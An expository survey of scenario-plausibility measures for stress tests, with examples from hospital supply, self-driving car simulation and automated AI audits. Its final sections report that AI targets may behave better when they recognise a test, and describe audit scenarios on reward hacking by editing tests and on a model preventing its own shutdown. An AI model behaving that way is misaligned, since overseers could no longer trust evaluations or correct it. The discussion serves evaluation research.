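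Breuer and colleagues list this dependence among the open problems that they solve. Fixing the distance instead of the probability removes it. At a squared distance of 6.0, the largest surge stays at 2.4 however many factors the model has, because the searcher gains nothing by moving the irrelevant ones. However, as factors are added, a region of fixed size soon excludes ordinary conditions. With 50 factors and a squared-distance limit of 10, fewer than one ordinary week in a billion falls inside. An analyst who also used that limit to check recorded weeks would reject practically all of them.

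Traccucci and colleagues also describe a method that avoids the problem by starting from the loss and finding the nearest scenario that produces it. If the hospitals run out of stock when surge and delay add up to 6, the nearest such week has both at +3, and unrelated factors do not affect the result.

Using more factors also requires more data. With 50 factors, the covariance matrix has 1,275 separate entries. If the hospitals estimate these from two years of weekly records, new, ordinary weeks will have an average squared distance of about 100, twice what it should be, because the estimated matrix understates the variation in some directions. With less than a year of records, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used without a simplifying assumption.

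A tester often wants to stress one factor and must then choose values for the others. Breuer and colleagues show that setting them to their expected values given the stressed factors makes the scenario more plausible than the other approaches in the literature do. With a surge of 3, the expected delay is 2.4 and the squared distance is 9, all of it from the surge. Leaving the delay at its normal value of 0 raises the squared distance to 25. In this case, that choice produces both a less plausible week and a milder test.

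### When the correlations change

All these figures take the correlation of 0.8 for granted, but it could disappear if the supplier moved its stock to a region with different epidemics. Chmielowski (2026), in *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests*, proposes a measure of how plausible such a change is. He works at Fulcrum Asset Management, and his interest is in portfolios that lose money when markets stop moving together as expected. For a change from covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$ to $\Sigma_2$ with the averages held fixed, he uses

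$$d = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\textstyle\sum_i (\log \lambda_i)^2}, \qquad \text{plausibility} = e^{-d}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$, the factors by which the variance grows or shrinks in different directions. No change at all has a plausibility of 1. For the hospitals, a rise in the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 0.61, a fall to zero 0.30 and a reversal to −0.8 only 0.11. If the average moves and the covariance stays put, the same geometry gives back the Mahalanobis distance.

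The score does not depend on how the analyst describes the factors. An investor can describe a portfolio by its equities and bonds, or by a 60/40 mix of the two and the gap between their returns. Raising the correlation of equities and bonds from 0 to 0.1 also changes the variances of the mix and the gap, so a rule to change correlations but not variances would allow different changes under each description. Chmielowski therefore calls a change a correlation stress if it preserves the determinant of the covariance matrix. By that definition, the reversal to −0.8 is a correlation stress, while the fall to zero is a broader change of covariance.

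His method can also fill in correlations the tester didn't specify, much as the conditional expectation fills in a missing delay. In his example, equities, bonds and commodities start out uncorrelated, and a manager raises the equity-bond correlation to 0.10 and the equity-commodity correlation to 0.20. The nearest covariance matrix consistent with both changes has a bond-commodity correlation of about 0.03.

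The score $e^{-d}$ is useful for ranking changes, but it is not a probability, and it does not reflect the evidence for the original correlation. The fall from 0.8 to zero scores 0.30 whether the hospitals estimated the 0.8 from 20 weeks of data or 2,000, and whether or not the supplier has just announced a move, so the score does not mean the fall has a 30% chance of happening.

### Distances between distributions

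Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, go further and let a scenario be a whole distribution of outcomes. They search for the worst one within a fixed relative entropy of the baseline. Relative entropy is

$$I(P\,\|\,P_0) = \int \log\frac{dP}{dP_0}\,dP$$

where $P_0$ is the baseline and $P$ the altered distribution. It is the average evidence against the baseline, in log units, from one week drawn from $P$. If the average week moves to a surge and delay of 3 while the variances and correlation stay the same, the relative entropy is 5, or half the squared Mahalanobis distance.

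Suppose the baseline gives a port closure a probability of 1 in 10,000 per week, and the scenario raises it to 1 in 100. The relative entropy is 0.036. If the baseline probability is 1 in 100 million, the relative entropy is still only 0.13. But if the baseline probability is zero, the relative entropy is infinite, because a single closure would prove the baseline wrong. The same scenario can therefore be close to the baseline or infinitely far from it, depending on a modelling choice that nobody may have thought about. A table of past weeks gives zero probability to anything that has not yet happened, while a bell curve gives some probability to every delay.

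Breuer and Csiszár discuss this weakness in a companion paper, *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (2013). They concede that ruling out everything to which the baseline gives no probability is sometimes hard to justify. They reply that even if the truly plausible set is wider than the one they search, the search is still sound if the worst expected loss is nearly the same in both. This works well when an allowed distribution is close to the excluded one and produces a similar loss. For example, if a generator produces delays in whole days and the baseline is a smooth curve, the relative entropy is infinite, but a slightly smeared version of the same delays is allowed and causes the hospitals about the same loss. A port closure has no such substitute when the record contains no long delays. They also note that no axioms single out relative entropy for this purpose, and that someone has to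 choose the radius by hand.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the weeks in one distribution must move to match the other. Rounding every delay to the nearest whole day moves the weeks by about a quarter of a day on average, so the rounded and unrounded delays are close. The distance stays finite even when a scenario includes unprecedented delays. If 1% of weeks gain an unprecedented 30 days of delay, the scenario is 0.3 days from the baseline. However, someone must decide how many days of delay equal one standard deviation of demand before the distance can cover both.

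De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, use the Wasserstein distance to compare generated driving scenarios with observed ones. They want the generated set to represent real traffic and cover its variety. They object to an earlier comparison that looked at speeds and gaps between cars separately, since both could match while the relation between them was wrong. They prefer the Wasserstein distance to relative entropy mostly on practical grounds, because they can estimate it directly from two samples, whereas the alternatives require a density and an integral over many dimensions.

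It is still a score for a whole set, so one impossible week in 1,000 can leave it almost unchanged. A week 3 standard deviations from the nearest real one adds only about 0.003 to the average distance.

### Simulated crashes and real ones

In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared real and synthetic crashes of self-driving cars, both set against set and scenario against scenario. The real crashes come from reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Of 603 reports, the researchers dropped 67 early ones that were hard to read and 254 in which the car was not driving itself, which left 282. The synthetic crashes come from DeepScenario, a public collection of driving scenarios made by searching for dangerous situations in a simulator with a San Francisco map. The researchers removed one doubtful case from this collection, which left 1,049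 collisions.

Only five attributes could be extracted from both sources: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. The two sets differ a great deal on these attributes.

| Share of collisions | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

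Much of the gap comes from how DeepScenario set up its search. It used two kinds of weather and two times of day in equal measure, and roads with no unusual conditions.

To compare individual crashes, Song and colleagues turned each one into a string of 32 zeros and ones, compressed the strings to six dimensions and measured the straight-line distances between them. They counted each distinct combination once, which left 40 real crashes and 24 synthetic ones. Seventeen of the synthetic crashes exactly matched a real one. The most isolated synthetic crash was 1.07 from its nearest real crash, while the most isolated real crash was 1.40 from its nearest real neighbour. Sorting the crashes into six clusters did not separate real from synthetic either. Song and colleagues conclude that the synthetic crashes are similar to the real ones, although they occur in very different proportions.

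That result is limited because the 24 synthetic crashes are every combination of two kinds of weather, two light levels and six types of collision, so the test compared the simulator's available settings with the real reports. Before compression, two crashes that differ in one attribute are 1.41 apart, so a gap of 1.07 amounts to roughly one attribute. The comparison does not include speeds, positions or manoeuvres. DeepScenario's first author confirmed in an interview that the simulator differed visibly from reality, and the paper mentions vehicles that fly into the air after a collision. A rear-end crash in clear daylight that ended that way would still count as an exact match for a real one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that five attributes are few and recommend adding the vehicles' movements.

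### Ordinary weeks or past failures

Song and colleagues measured distance from past failures. The hospital group could measure from ordinary weeks instead, and this choice can reverse which scenario looks more realistic. Suppose past shortages cluster around a surge and delay of 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 and no correlation between them. The week with both at +3 has a squared distance of 10 from ordinary weeks and only 2 from past shortages. If the two agents start their ordering spiral in an exactly average week, that week has a squared distance of 0 from ordinary weeks and 50 from past shortages.

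A distance covers only the quantities that someone has chosen to record, and neither figure includes the spiral's odd feature, its number of orders per hour. If the analyst adds that as a third factor, the spiral moves far away from ordinary weeks too.

Records of ordinary operation are plentiful, but they contain no crashes or shortages, so any failure looks unusual compared with them. Past failures are the right kind of event to compare against, but there are few of them, and they reflect where and when people ran the system. For example, San Francisco had rain on 18.6% of days in 2023, but only 5.0% of the real crashes happened in rain. It is more likely that the companies tested less in the rain than that a rainy day was about a quarter as dangerous as a dry one, but Song and colleagues had no records of the test schedules and could not check.

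Past failures are also a poor guide to failures that have not happened yet. The real set contains one collision with a pedestrian, while the synthetic set contains 106. A developer who tuned the search to match the real proportions would discard nearly all of those 106, although they are the crashes a city would most want to prevent. Song and colleagues advise using real proportions to inform the search, but they also recommend following up any new type of collision it finds with field tests, then adjusting the proportions.

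It is better to split the scenario. Song and colleagues suggest, as future work, comparing the simulated traffic around the car with ordinary human traffic, for which large datasets exist, and studying the driving software's behaviour separately. The hospital group could likewise compare the surge and delay with ordinary weeks, and compare how the shortage unfolds with earlier shortages, if it has any. A poor match with earlier shortages would then be a reason to examine the mechanism rather than discard the scenario.

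### New is not the same as impossible

Even with a well-chosen reference set, distance measures how new a scenario is, and many scenarios that have never occurred are possible. Rebonato, Kainth and Melin make this point about climate risk, where analysts cannot build scenarios by resampling history because the damages have not happened yet. Users of these scenarios can hardly assign even rough probabilities to them.

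Distance from the average can also make an unrealistic scenario look realistic. Suppose the supplier ships half its orders from a local warehouse in 1 day and the other half by sea in 29 days. The average delay is 15 days, so a 15-day delay has a distance of zero, even though no route takes 15 days. The actual delays of 1 and 29 days are each one standard deviation from the average.

One reply is to measure distance from an expected future instead of the past. Vallotto (2025), writing for the European Central Bank, uses both to assess the scenarios in EU-wide bank stress tests. Some indicators compare a scenario with historical regularities and past extremes, while others compare it with the range of outcomes that a macroeconomic model projects from current conditions. Measuring from an expected future helps when people know what has changed. For example, if they know that the hospitals'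 supplier has just switched to a distant port, they can raise the expected delay before the first late delivery. But the model still relies on past data for how its variables move together, so it offers little help with a mechanism that has never operated.

Another reply is to measure an event's consequences rather than its cause. The port may never have closed, but a strike may once have held up deliveries for 30 days, and either event could leave a hospital without bandages. By this measure, many scenarios that look unprecedented do have precedents, but the ordering spiral still doesn't, because demand, deliveries and orders feed back into one another in a way that has no parallel in a strike.

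Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2021), in *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*, give the most useful answer, which is to draw only a limited conclusion from the measure. They study the scenarios that clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, use to size their reserves. One of their scores divides the probability density of a scenario by that of the most plausible scenario that causes at least the same loss. They advise using this score to justify not rejecting a scenario, but never to justify accepting one.

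In one bond example, a new scenario caused about 2.2 times the loss of the old one and had about 19 times the probability density, so the old scenario was both too mild and too implausible. The same comparison can preserve a finding from the hospital search when the scenario that produced it is implausible. Suppose the search returns a week in which a surge of 4 and a delay of 2 cause a shortage. Its squared distance is 20, and under a normal model its score is only 0.7%, because a week with both at 3 causes the same shortage at a squared distance of 10. The hospitals should replace the first week with the second and keep the finding, since they run out of stock in both.

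## Natural behaviour, physical feasibility and avoidability

A scenario can match crash records on weather, lighting and type of collision and still contain a car that moves as no driver would. Researchers who simulate traffic therefore also score the movement, checking whether it looks natural, whether a real vehicle could do it, and whether a competent driver in the tested car would have avoided the collision.

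### Scores for natural driving

Most of these scores start from a vehicle's position, sampled about every tenth of a second. The change in position over time gives speed, the change in speed gives acceleration, and the change in acceleration gives jerk. The off-road rate is the share of scenarios in which a vehicle leaves the drivable area.

Jerk is hard to measure accurately from position data. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that when positions are accurate to about a centimetre, taking differences three times produces an apparent jerk of around 20 m/s³ even in smooth motion. This exceeds their own limit of 12.65 m/s³, so an ordinary drive would fail unless the data were smoothed first.

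*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 studies and found more than 160 metrics. The studies measured realism more often than any other quality, but rarely in the same way.

| Measure | Studies | Share of the 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate, as a flaw | 13 | 14% |
| Final distance from the recorded path | 12 | 13% |
| Average distance from the recorded path | 11 | 12% |
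| Off-road rate | 8 | 9% |
| Acceleration | 4 | 4% |
| Solution rate (whether an escape exists) | 2 | 2% |
| Waymo sim-agents benchmark | 1 | 1% |

Jerk does not appear by name in the survey's lists, although a few studies measure comfort or smoothness. The survey lists acceleration under criticality, meaning how dangerous a scenario is, so hard braking can raise a scenario's danger score in one study and lower its realism score in another. Similarly, four of the 13 studies that treat collisions as a flaw in the traffic also use a collision rate to show that their scenarios are dangerous or effective. The two distance measures penalise any departure from the recording, so if the recorded drive was uneventful, they penalise any crash.

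The Waymo benchmark scores how likely the recorded future is under 32 simulated ones. It combines separate scores for how vehicles move, how they interact and how they keep to the map. The scores *SaFeR* reports for five traffic models are consistent with weights of 20%, 45% and 35% respectively, so unnatural movement lowers the overall score only a little. On nuPlan, a large driving dataset, SaFeR's own traffic model scores 0.676 overall. If its movement score fell to zero, its overall score would still be about 0.59, higher than two of the four other models' scores.

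Fauth (2025), in *Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, considers the benchmark limited in assessing multimodality, or whether a simulator reproduces the different things drivers might do next. He also warns that annotation errors in the recordings can distort such scores. A generator that concentrates on crashes would also score badly, even if the crashes were realistic, because the recorded drives are uneventful. SaFeR therefore reports the composite score for its ordinary traffic and compares the adversary's speeds and accelerations with those of the original vehicle.

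### Real crashes that break the rules

A rule fitted to ordinary driving can reject crashes that really happen. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance-camera videos of road accidents. They excluded unavoidable collisions and videos that were hard to analyse or had too little footage before the crash, which left about 144 crashes. They used off-the-shelf vision software to extract approximate paths for 385 road users, and labelled what each one did.

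Of the 117 manoeuvres labelled unsafe, 83 were failures to react. A car that drives into a crossing bicycle at a steady speed has no jerk and a perfect acceleration score. The labels also include 111 swerves, 86 of them safe responses, yet limits on jerk and sideways acceleration penalise swerving.

SEAL, an earlier generator, treats a scenario as less realistic if a vehicle leaves the road. Stoler and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SEAL, drop this penalty because off-road manoeuvres are common in real crashes and need not be implausible. They do not report how common these manoeuvres are.

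The method trains a neural network to place similar behaviour close together. The network learns first from everyday drives, which a formula labels safe, neutral or unsafe by comparing the risk of what the driver did with the risk of simply carrying on. It then learns from the crash videos. To build a test, a prediction model generates 32 possible paths for another vehicle. The method keeps the six that come closest to the tested car's earlier paths and selects the one most similar to recorded unsafe behaviour. This replaced the scoring rules in SEAL and in CAT, a generator that favours near-collisions.

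The researchers then trained driving software on 400 base scenarios with the old and new rules and tested it in seven settings. The average success rate rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. The paper's headline gain of 9.2% is relative. Crash rates hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from cars leaving the road less often. Success rates also varied by several points between training runs, so the benefit is modest.

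The Wasserstein distance between the accelerations of SEAL's adversaries and those of the original vehicles fell from 0.160 to 0.117, while the distance for changes of heading stayed at 0.135. The new scenarios were also milder, with tested cars succeeding in 39.1% of them, compared with 33.2% under SEAL's own rule. The paper does not compare results with and without the off-road penalty, so the case for dropping it depends on the crash videos rather than the experiment.

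The penalty for leaving the road still makes sense before a conflict begins, since a car that drives along the pavement for no reason is a fault in the simulator. Once two vehicles are about to collide, leaving the road may be the most realistic response for either of them. The hospital group would face the same choice with a cap on orders per hour. If the cap were based on ordinary purchasing, it would cut off the ordering spiral just as it became worth studying.

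### Replacing the driver

Even a natural, physically possible crash may say nothing about the tested software, because nobody could have avoided it. Xiao and colleagues present a method, CARS, that checks this by replaying the collision with a different driver. They hold the other vehicle's path fixed and keep the tested car on its recorded route, but let a reference driver control the car's speed. The collision counts against the software only if

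$$C(\xi_{\text{ADS}})=1 \quad\text{and}\quad C(\xi_{\text{CCD}})=0$$

where $C$ is 1 for a collision and 0 for an escape, $\xi_{\text{ADS}}$ is the original run and $\xi_{\text{CCD}}$ the replay with a "careful and competent driver". The term comes from UN Regulation 157. Their main reference is the regulation's Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), which reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s², more gently when the danger is smaller.

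CARS also generates collisions, using a model trained on recorded traffic to generate the movements of one nearby vehicle. Further training rewards the model when that vehicle approaches and hits the tested car. To measure physical feasibility, Xiao and colleagues count the time steps in which the nearby vehicle exceeds 7 m/s² of acceleration or braking, 12.65 m/s³ of jerk or 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

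They applied the same checks to three other generators. STRIVE searches the latent variables of a learned traffic model, SafeSim steers a diffusion model towards collisions, and Bezier-CAT is their own rule-based imitation of CAT, which sends a vehicle along a smooth curve to intercept the tested car. They also used two more reference drivers as cross-checks: a Japanese model of the careful and competent driver (CC-JP) and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances.

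| Generator | Attributable under FSM | Under CC-JP | Under RSS | Infeasible time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

Bezier-CAT's result is easy to believe because its vehicles reached an average peak acceleration of 29 m/s², about three times gravity, and at their peak turned more than one and a half full rotations a second.

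The other gaps are harder to interpret. STRIVE and SafeSim had average peak accelerations of 6.1 and 6.6 m/s², both within the limit, but average peak jerks of 41.5 and 24.9 m/s³. SafeSim's sideways acceleration was also usually low, so its infeasibility score comes mainly from jerk, the noisiest of the three quantities. The limits also reflect regulations rather than what a car can do. On dry tarmac, a modern car can brake harder than 7 m/s² and corner at more than 6 m/s². For the roundabout recordings, the researchers had to subtract the sideways acceleration that the bend itself requires, which is already 4 m/s² at 36 km/h on a bend with a radius of 25 metres.

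Xiao and colleagues built CARS, chose the limits and the reference drivers, ran the rival generators and scored all the results themselves. SafeSim produced only about 29 collisions in their test, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%. However, their published reward has no term for the reference driver, so the training did not optimise the attribution score directly. CARS's score also stayed at 86% or more when they replaced the driving software under test with two alternatives. Their code is public, so another group could repeat the comparison with its own limits.

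### Three careful drivers disagree

All three reference drivers escaped in 73.8% of the 408 CARS collisions, and none escaped in 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24%, or about 98 collisions, count as avoidable depends on which driver is the reference. The drivers' ranking also changes with the collision set, as CC-JP escaped the fewest CARS collisions but the most Bezier-CAT ones.

Xiao and colleagues consider these disagreements informative because they mark the cases where responsibility is debatable. A developer who publishes only the FSM figure would hide the disagreements.

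The FSM driver brakes but never steers. If it avoids a collision, the collision was avoidable, at least in the replay, but some of the collisions it fails to avoid might have been avoided by swerving. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe 88.7% as a lower limit on the share of avoidable collisions. The restriction matters most on roundabouts, where vehicles converge from the side and the share fell to 57.5%. As specified, the FSM driver also brakes only when the other vehicle is moving sideways towards it, so it would not respond to a car that stops ahead in the same lane.

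The fixed path can make it too easy for the reference driver to escape. CARS trains the other vehicle to close in on the tested car, but when the reference driver brakes in the replay, that vehicle continues to where the car would have been, whereas a responsive adversary might have hit it. The lower limit holds for collisions with a vehicle that never reacts, which is a better model of a distracted driver than of an aggressive one. CARS also uses only one adversary at a time and includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

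### Building an escape into the search

Replaying collisions afterwards wastes the effort spent on those that fail the check. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, make the search avoid them in the first place. They use the "largest feasible region", the set of situations from which the tested car can still escape. "Feasible" in this phrase refers to avoidability and not to the laws of physics. For a situation $s$, they define

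$$V(s)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is a way of driving the tested car and $h$ is $-1$ when every other vehicle is at a safe distance and a positive number when one is too close. The maximum picks out the worst moment of the drive, and the minimum picks the driving policy whose worst moment is least bad. If $V(s)$ is zero or less, at least one policy stays safe throughout.

Nobody can try every policy, so a neural network estimates $V$ from recorded simulator runs. The runs use several kinds of driving software, because runs with only one would show only the situations that one can survive. FREA then trains another vehicle to threaten the tested car. While the tested car is inside the region where escape is possible, the other vehicle earns its usual reward for dangerous behaviour. When the tested car leaves that region, the training instead favours moves that make escape possible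 again. In tests, a version without this guidance produced the most dangerous scenarios, but FREA still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic.

SaFeR uses the same region but adds a stricter check on naturalness. Every half second, its traffic model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning. The adversary may choose only from the 20 most probable. It takes the one that brings it closest to the tested car, unless that would make a collision unavoidable.

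SaFeR compares its method with others, including FREA, by running each scenario twice. In one run, the tested car repeats its recorded path regardless of what happens, and the collision rate, the share of scenarios that end in a collision, measures how dangerous the adversary is. In the other, a learned planner drives the car, and the solution rate is the share of scenarios it handles safely. On Waymo's recordings, FREA had a collision rate of 53.6% and a solution rate of 71.9%, while SaFeR had a collision rate of 76.1% and a solution rate of 86.5%. Without the feasibility rule, SaFeR's collision rate rose to 82.7% but its solution rate fell to 52.7%, so the rule removes many impossible situations while making the scenarios only slightly less dangerous.

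These figures, too, come from the winning method's own developers. SaFeR's network learned what is escapable partly from runs by the same planner that determines the solution rate, so the planner and the network are not independent. A high solution rate can also mean that the adversary poses little threat. When SaFeR was limited to the 10 most probable moves, its solution rate rose to 90.1%, but it caused collisions in only 20.3% of scenarios.

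CARS and FREA also set different standards for the tested car. FREA accepts a scenario if any policy could avoid the collision, even one that starts a perfect swerve almost instantly. CARS uses a careful driver who needs three quarters of a second to react, so some collisions that FREA treats as avoidable would count as unavoidable under CARS. FREA's standard suits a developer who wants to find where the car could do better. An inspector who has to assign blame needs a standard closer to the one in CARS, although it is debatable whether a computer should be allowed a human's reaction time.

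### Whether to discard an unavoidable failure

Xiao and colleagues call a scenario in which the reference driver also crashes "a weak failure case" for the tested system. If every driver would have crashed, the collision doesn't show whether the software is good or bad. Such a scenario is also poor training material, since no action would have led to a better result. Chen and colleagues exclude these cases because they want to test and improve the car's decisions. A developer who counts them in a failure rate might spend months trying to fix crashes that no software could prevent.

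Whether a failure is unavoidable depends on when the replay starts. In CARS, the reference driver starts at the tested car's recorded speed. With the FSM's reaction time and hardest braking, stopping takes about 53 metres from 20 m/s and about 18 metres from 10 m/s. If another car cuts in and stops instantly 30 metres ahead, the reference driver can avoid the collision only at the lower speed. Software that drives too fast into a busy junction could therefore crash, and the replay would classify the crash as unavoidable because the reference driver was also going too fast.

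A good driver can also make an unavoidable collision less severe. The crash videos show drivers braking before collisions they cannot prevent. Suppose the careful driver would have hit an obstacle at 5 m/s and the software hits it at 15 m/s. Under the CARS rule, the software is not at fault because both crash, even though its collision has nine times the energy.

Resilience planners still need scenarios with unavoidable failures, just as a bank has to survive a recession it could not have avoided. In a national drug shortage, hospitals have to decide which patients to treat first, whether or not the agents were to blame. A city that finds many unavoidable collisions at one junction can lower the speed limit or move the crossing.

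It is better to keep unavoidable failures that are feasible and plausible, but exclude them from the tested system's failure rate. The developer should replay each one from an earlier point and compare both whether harm occurs and how large it is. The planner can use the failures that remain unavoidable to decide on reserves.

### A reference for AI agents

Regulation 157 specifies a reaction time and a braking limit for a competent driver. There is no equivalent standard for the two hospital purchasing agents, because nobody has agreed how quickly a competent buyer should respond to a shortage or how much extra it may order.

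The obvious comparison is with a human buyer who has the same information. Someone who places orders twice a day could not take part in a spiral of hundreds of orders an hour, so almost every spiral would count against the agents. That seems fair when speed causes the spiral. But a human might also miss a sudden shortage at night that a competent agent should catch, and the agents would then be excused for missing it too.

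Another AI agent could match their speed, but if it runs on the same language model, it may share the fault under test. Both would then fail, and the failure would look unavoidable. A planner with perfect knowledge of future demand could prevent nearly any shortage, so even many shortages that no real buyer could foresee would look avoidable.

A simple published rule, such as topping up to a fixed stock level once a day, is a better starting point. If the rule prevents a shortage, that shortage was avoidable with very modest skill, but its failures prove little because it will often fail where a cleverer buyer would cope. The rule therefore gives a lower limit on how many shortages were avoidable, as a driver that can only brake does for crashes, and anyone can check it.

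Replaying one agent's orders while replacing the other agent, as CARS does with vehicles, could give the wrong answer about whether a failure was avoidable. Suppose the supplier has 100 boxes and each hospital needs 50, but each agent orders 80 in response to the other's large order. The tester replaces agent A with a rule that orders 50, but replays agent B's recorded order of 80. If the supplier serves B first, A's hospital gets only 20 boxes, and the shortage appears unavoidable. If B could respond to A's smaller order, it might also order 50, and neither hospital would run short.

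The tester should therefore run the scenario with A replaced, with B replaced and with both replaced, letting any remaining agent respond to the replacement. If replacing either agent alone prevents the shortage, each could have stopped the spiral by itself. If only replacing both prevents it, the failure was still avoidable, but replacing one agent at a time would not have revealed this.

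## Whether a judge can tell generated scenarios from real records

Every measure described so far requires someone to choose what to measure, such as jerk, distance or orders per hour. A discrimination test leaves that choice to a judge. The tester shows the judge one real record and one generated record, without labels, and asks which is real. If the judge does no better than chance over many pairs, it has found no difference it can use. A hospital manager who compares last winter's purchasing log with a simulated one might notice that nobody in the simulated log misspells a drug name, which an analyst probably wouldn't have thought to measure.

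A score near 50%, like other scores for a whole set, can hide impossible scenarios. Suppose nine in ten simulated logs are flawless, and the rest show a hospital treating more patients than it has beds. A careful judge always catches the impossible logs and guesses on the others, so it mistakes the simulated log for the real one in 45% of pairs. A faint oddity in every log could produce the same score.

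### Language models as judges of driving scenes

Human reviewers are too slow to compare thousands of pairs, so testers often use language models as judges. In *Reality Bites*, an early trial, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) took 64 scenes from DeepScenario, the collection of simulated driving that Song and colleagues compared with real crashes. They made eight variants of each scene by raising or lowering the other car's position, rotation, velocity or angular velocity by 1%. They gave each scene to three language models as a list of coordinates and speeds, and asked each model ten times whether the scene was realistic. On average, GPT-3.5 rated the scenes realistic 79.5% of the time, Llama2-13B 65.7% and Mistral-7B 47.0%.

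The coordinates are measured from a fixed point on the map, so a 1% change moves a car that is 270 metres from that point by 2.7 metres, which is most of the width of a lane. Wu and colleagues, however, replayed all 512 variants and judged them still realistic. The bigger weakness is that they counted all 576 scenes as realistic, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%, and the study did not test whether the models could reject an unrealistic scene.

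The same group, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), repeated the experiment with newer models in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*, and reported approval rates of 79.73% for Llama 4 Maverick, 73.64% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 61.27% for GPT-5. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-3.5, yet it scored lower. It may be a poor judge of traffic, or it may have detected real faults, since some DeepScenario vehicles fly into the air after a collision. Without scenes known to be unrealistic, nobody can tell which. The paper also suggests using its robustness score, which measures how consistently a model recognises these scenes as realistic, to guide the search for new scenarios. Such a search would favour scenes the model approves of, including any with faults it misses.

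Later judges also work from video. In *WorldLens* (2025), a model that can process images rates short generated driving clips on one quality at a time, from 1 to 10, and gives a written reason. Physical plausibility and overall realism get separate ratings. But the judge still rates each clip on its own, without a real clip for comparison.

### Audits in which one model tests another

Discrimination tests have a larger role in automated audits of language models. In an audit, one model, the auditor, builds a scenario that might draw out bad behaviour from another model, the target. The auditor starts from a seed instruction, such as a request to test whether the target cheats on programming tasks. It then writes the target's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the result of every command the target runs, with no real user or computer involved. In Petri, an open-source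 auditing tool from Anthropic, the auditor can also roll the conversation back and try another approach, so an audit is a small adversarial search. A third model scores the transcript.

Poor realism can hide real failures as well as create false ones, because a target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The classifier is meant to remove clues in the environment, such as inconsistent command results or an obviously planted temptation. It should leave clues that belong to the task, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, because these often trigger the behaviour under study. Anthropic concedes that the boundary is not always clear.

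On Claude models, the classifier produced a median reduction of 37% in how often targets said they suspected a test. Rewriting the seed instructions reduced it by 22%, and doing both reduced it by 47%. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that some missed the temptations once the auditor had hidden them better, so a fall in misbehaviour after such a change is not good evidence of a safer model. According to the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the filter is off by default and, when turned on, requires each move to have a realism score of at least 0.6.

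### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compare whole transcripts in pairs. For an audit transcript $a$ and real transcripts $r_1,\dots,r_N$, the realism win rate is

$$W(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge ranks } a \text{ as more realistic than } r_i\big]$$

An audit that beats 5 of 25 real transcripts has a win rate of 20%. The judge is a language model, and it is told in its prompt that one transcript comes from a test and the other from a real user.

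One common alternative is an absolute rating, in which the judge sees a single transcript and scores it from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Kissane and colleagues found that these scores cluster at a few values, and that the judge sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests. Another common alternative is to count how often the target says, without prompting, that it suspects a test, but this misses any target that suspects one and doesn't say so. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats voiced suspicion as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, and the model's ability to pick out the audit when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

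Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to find out what makes an audit look artificial. They wrote five seed instructions on reward hacking, which here means cheating to pass a test. The target has to fix a bug in a program, but one of the program's tests cannot be passed honestly, and the user has asked it not to change the tests. They ran ten audits per seed, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The average win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Absolute ratings also improved, and voiced suspicion fell. The judge described transcripts as "too clean" much less often, and the target's rate of cheating did not change significantly.

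These materials helped much less when the story was unusual. In another scenario, where the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real materials. A more detailed and realistic seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

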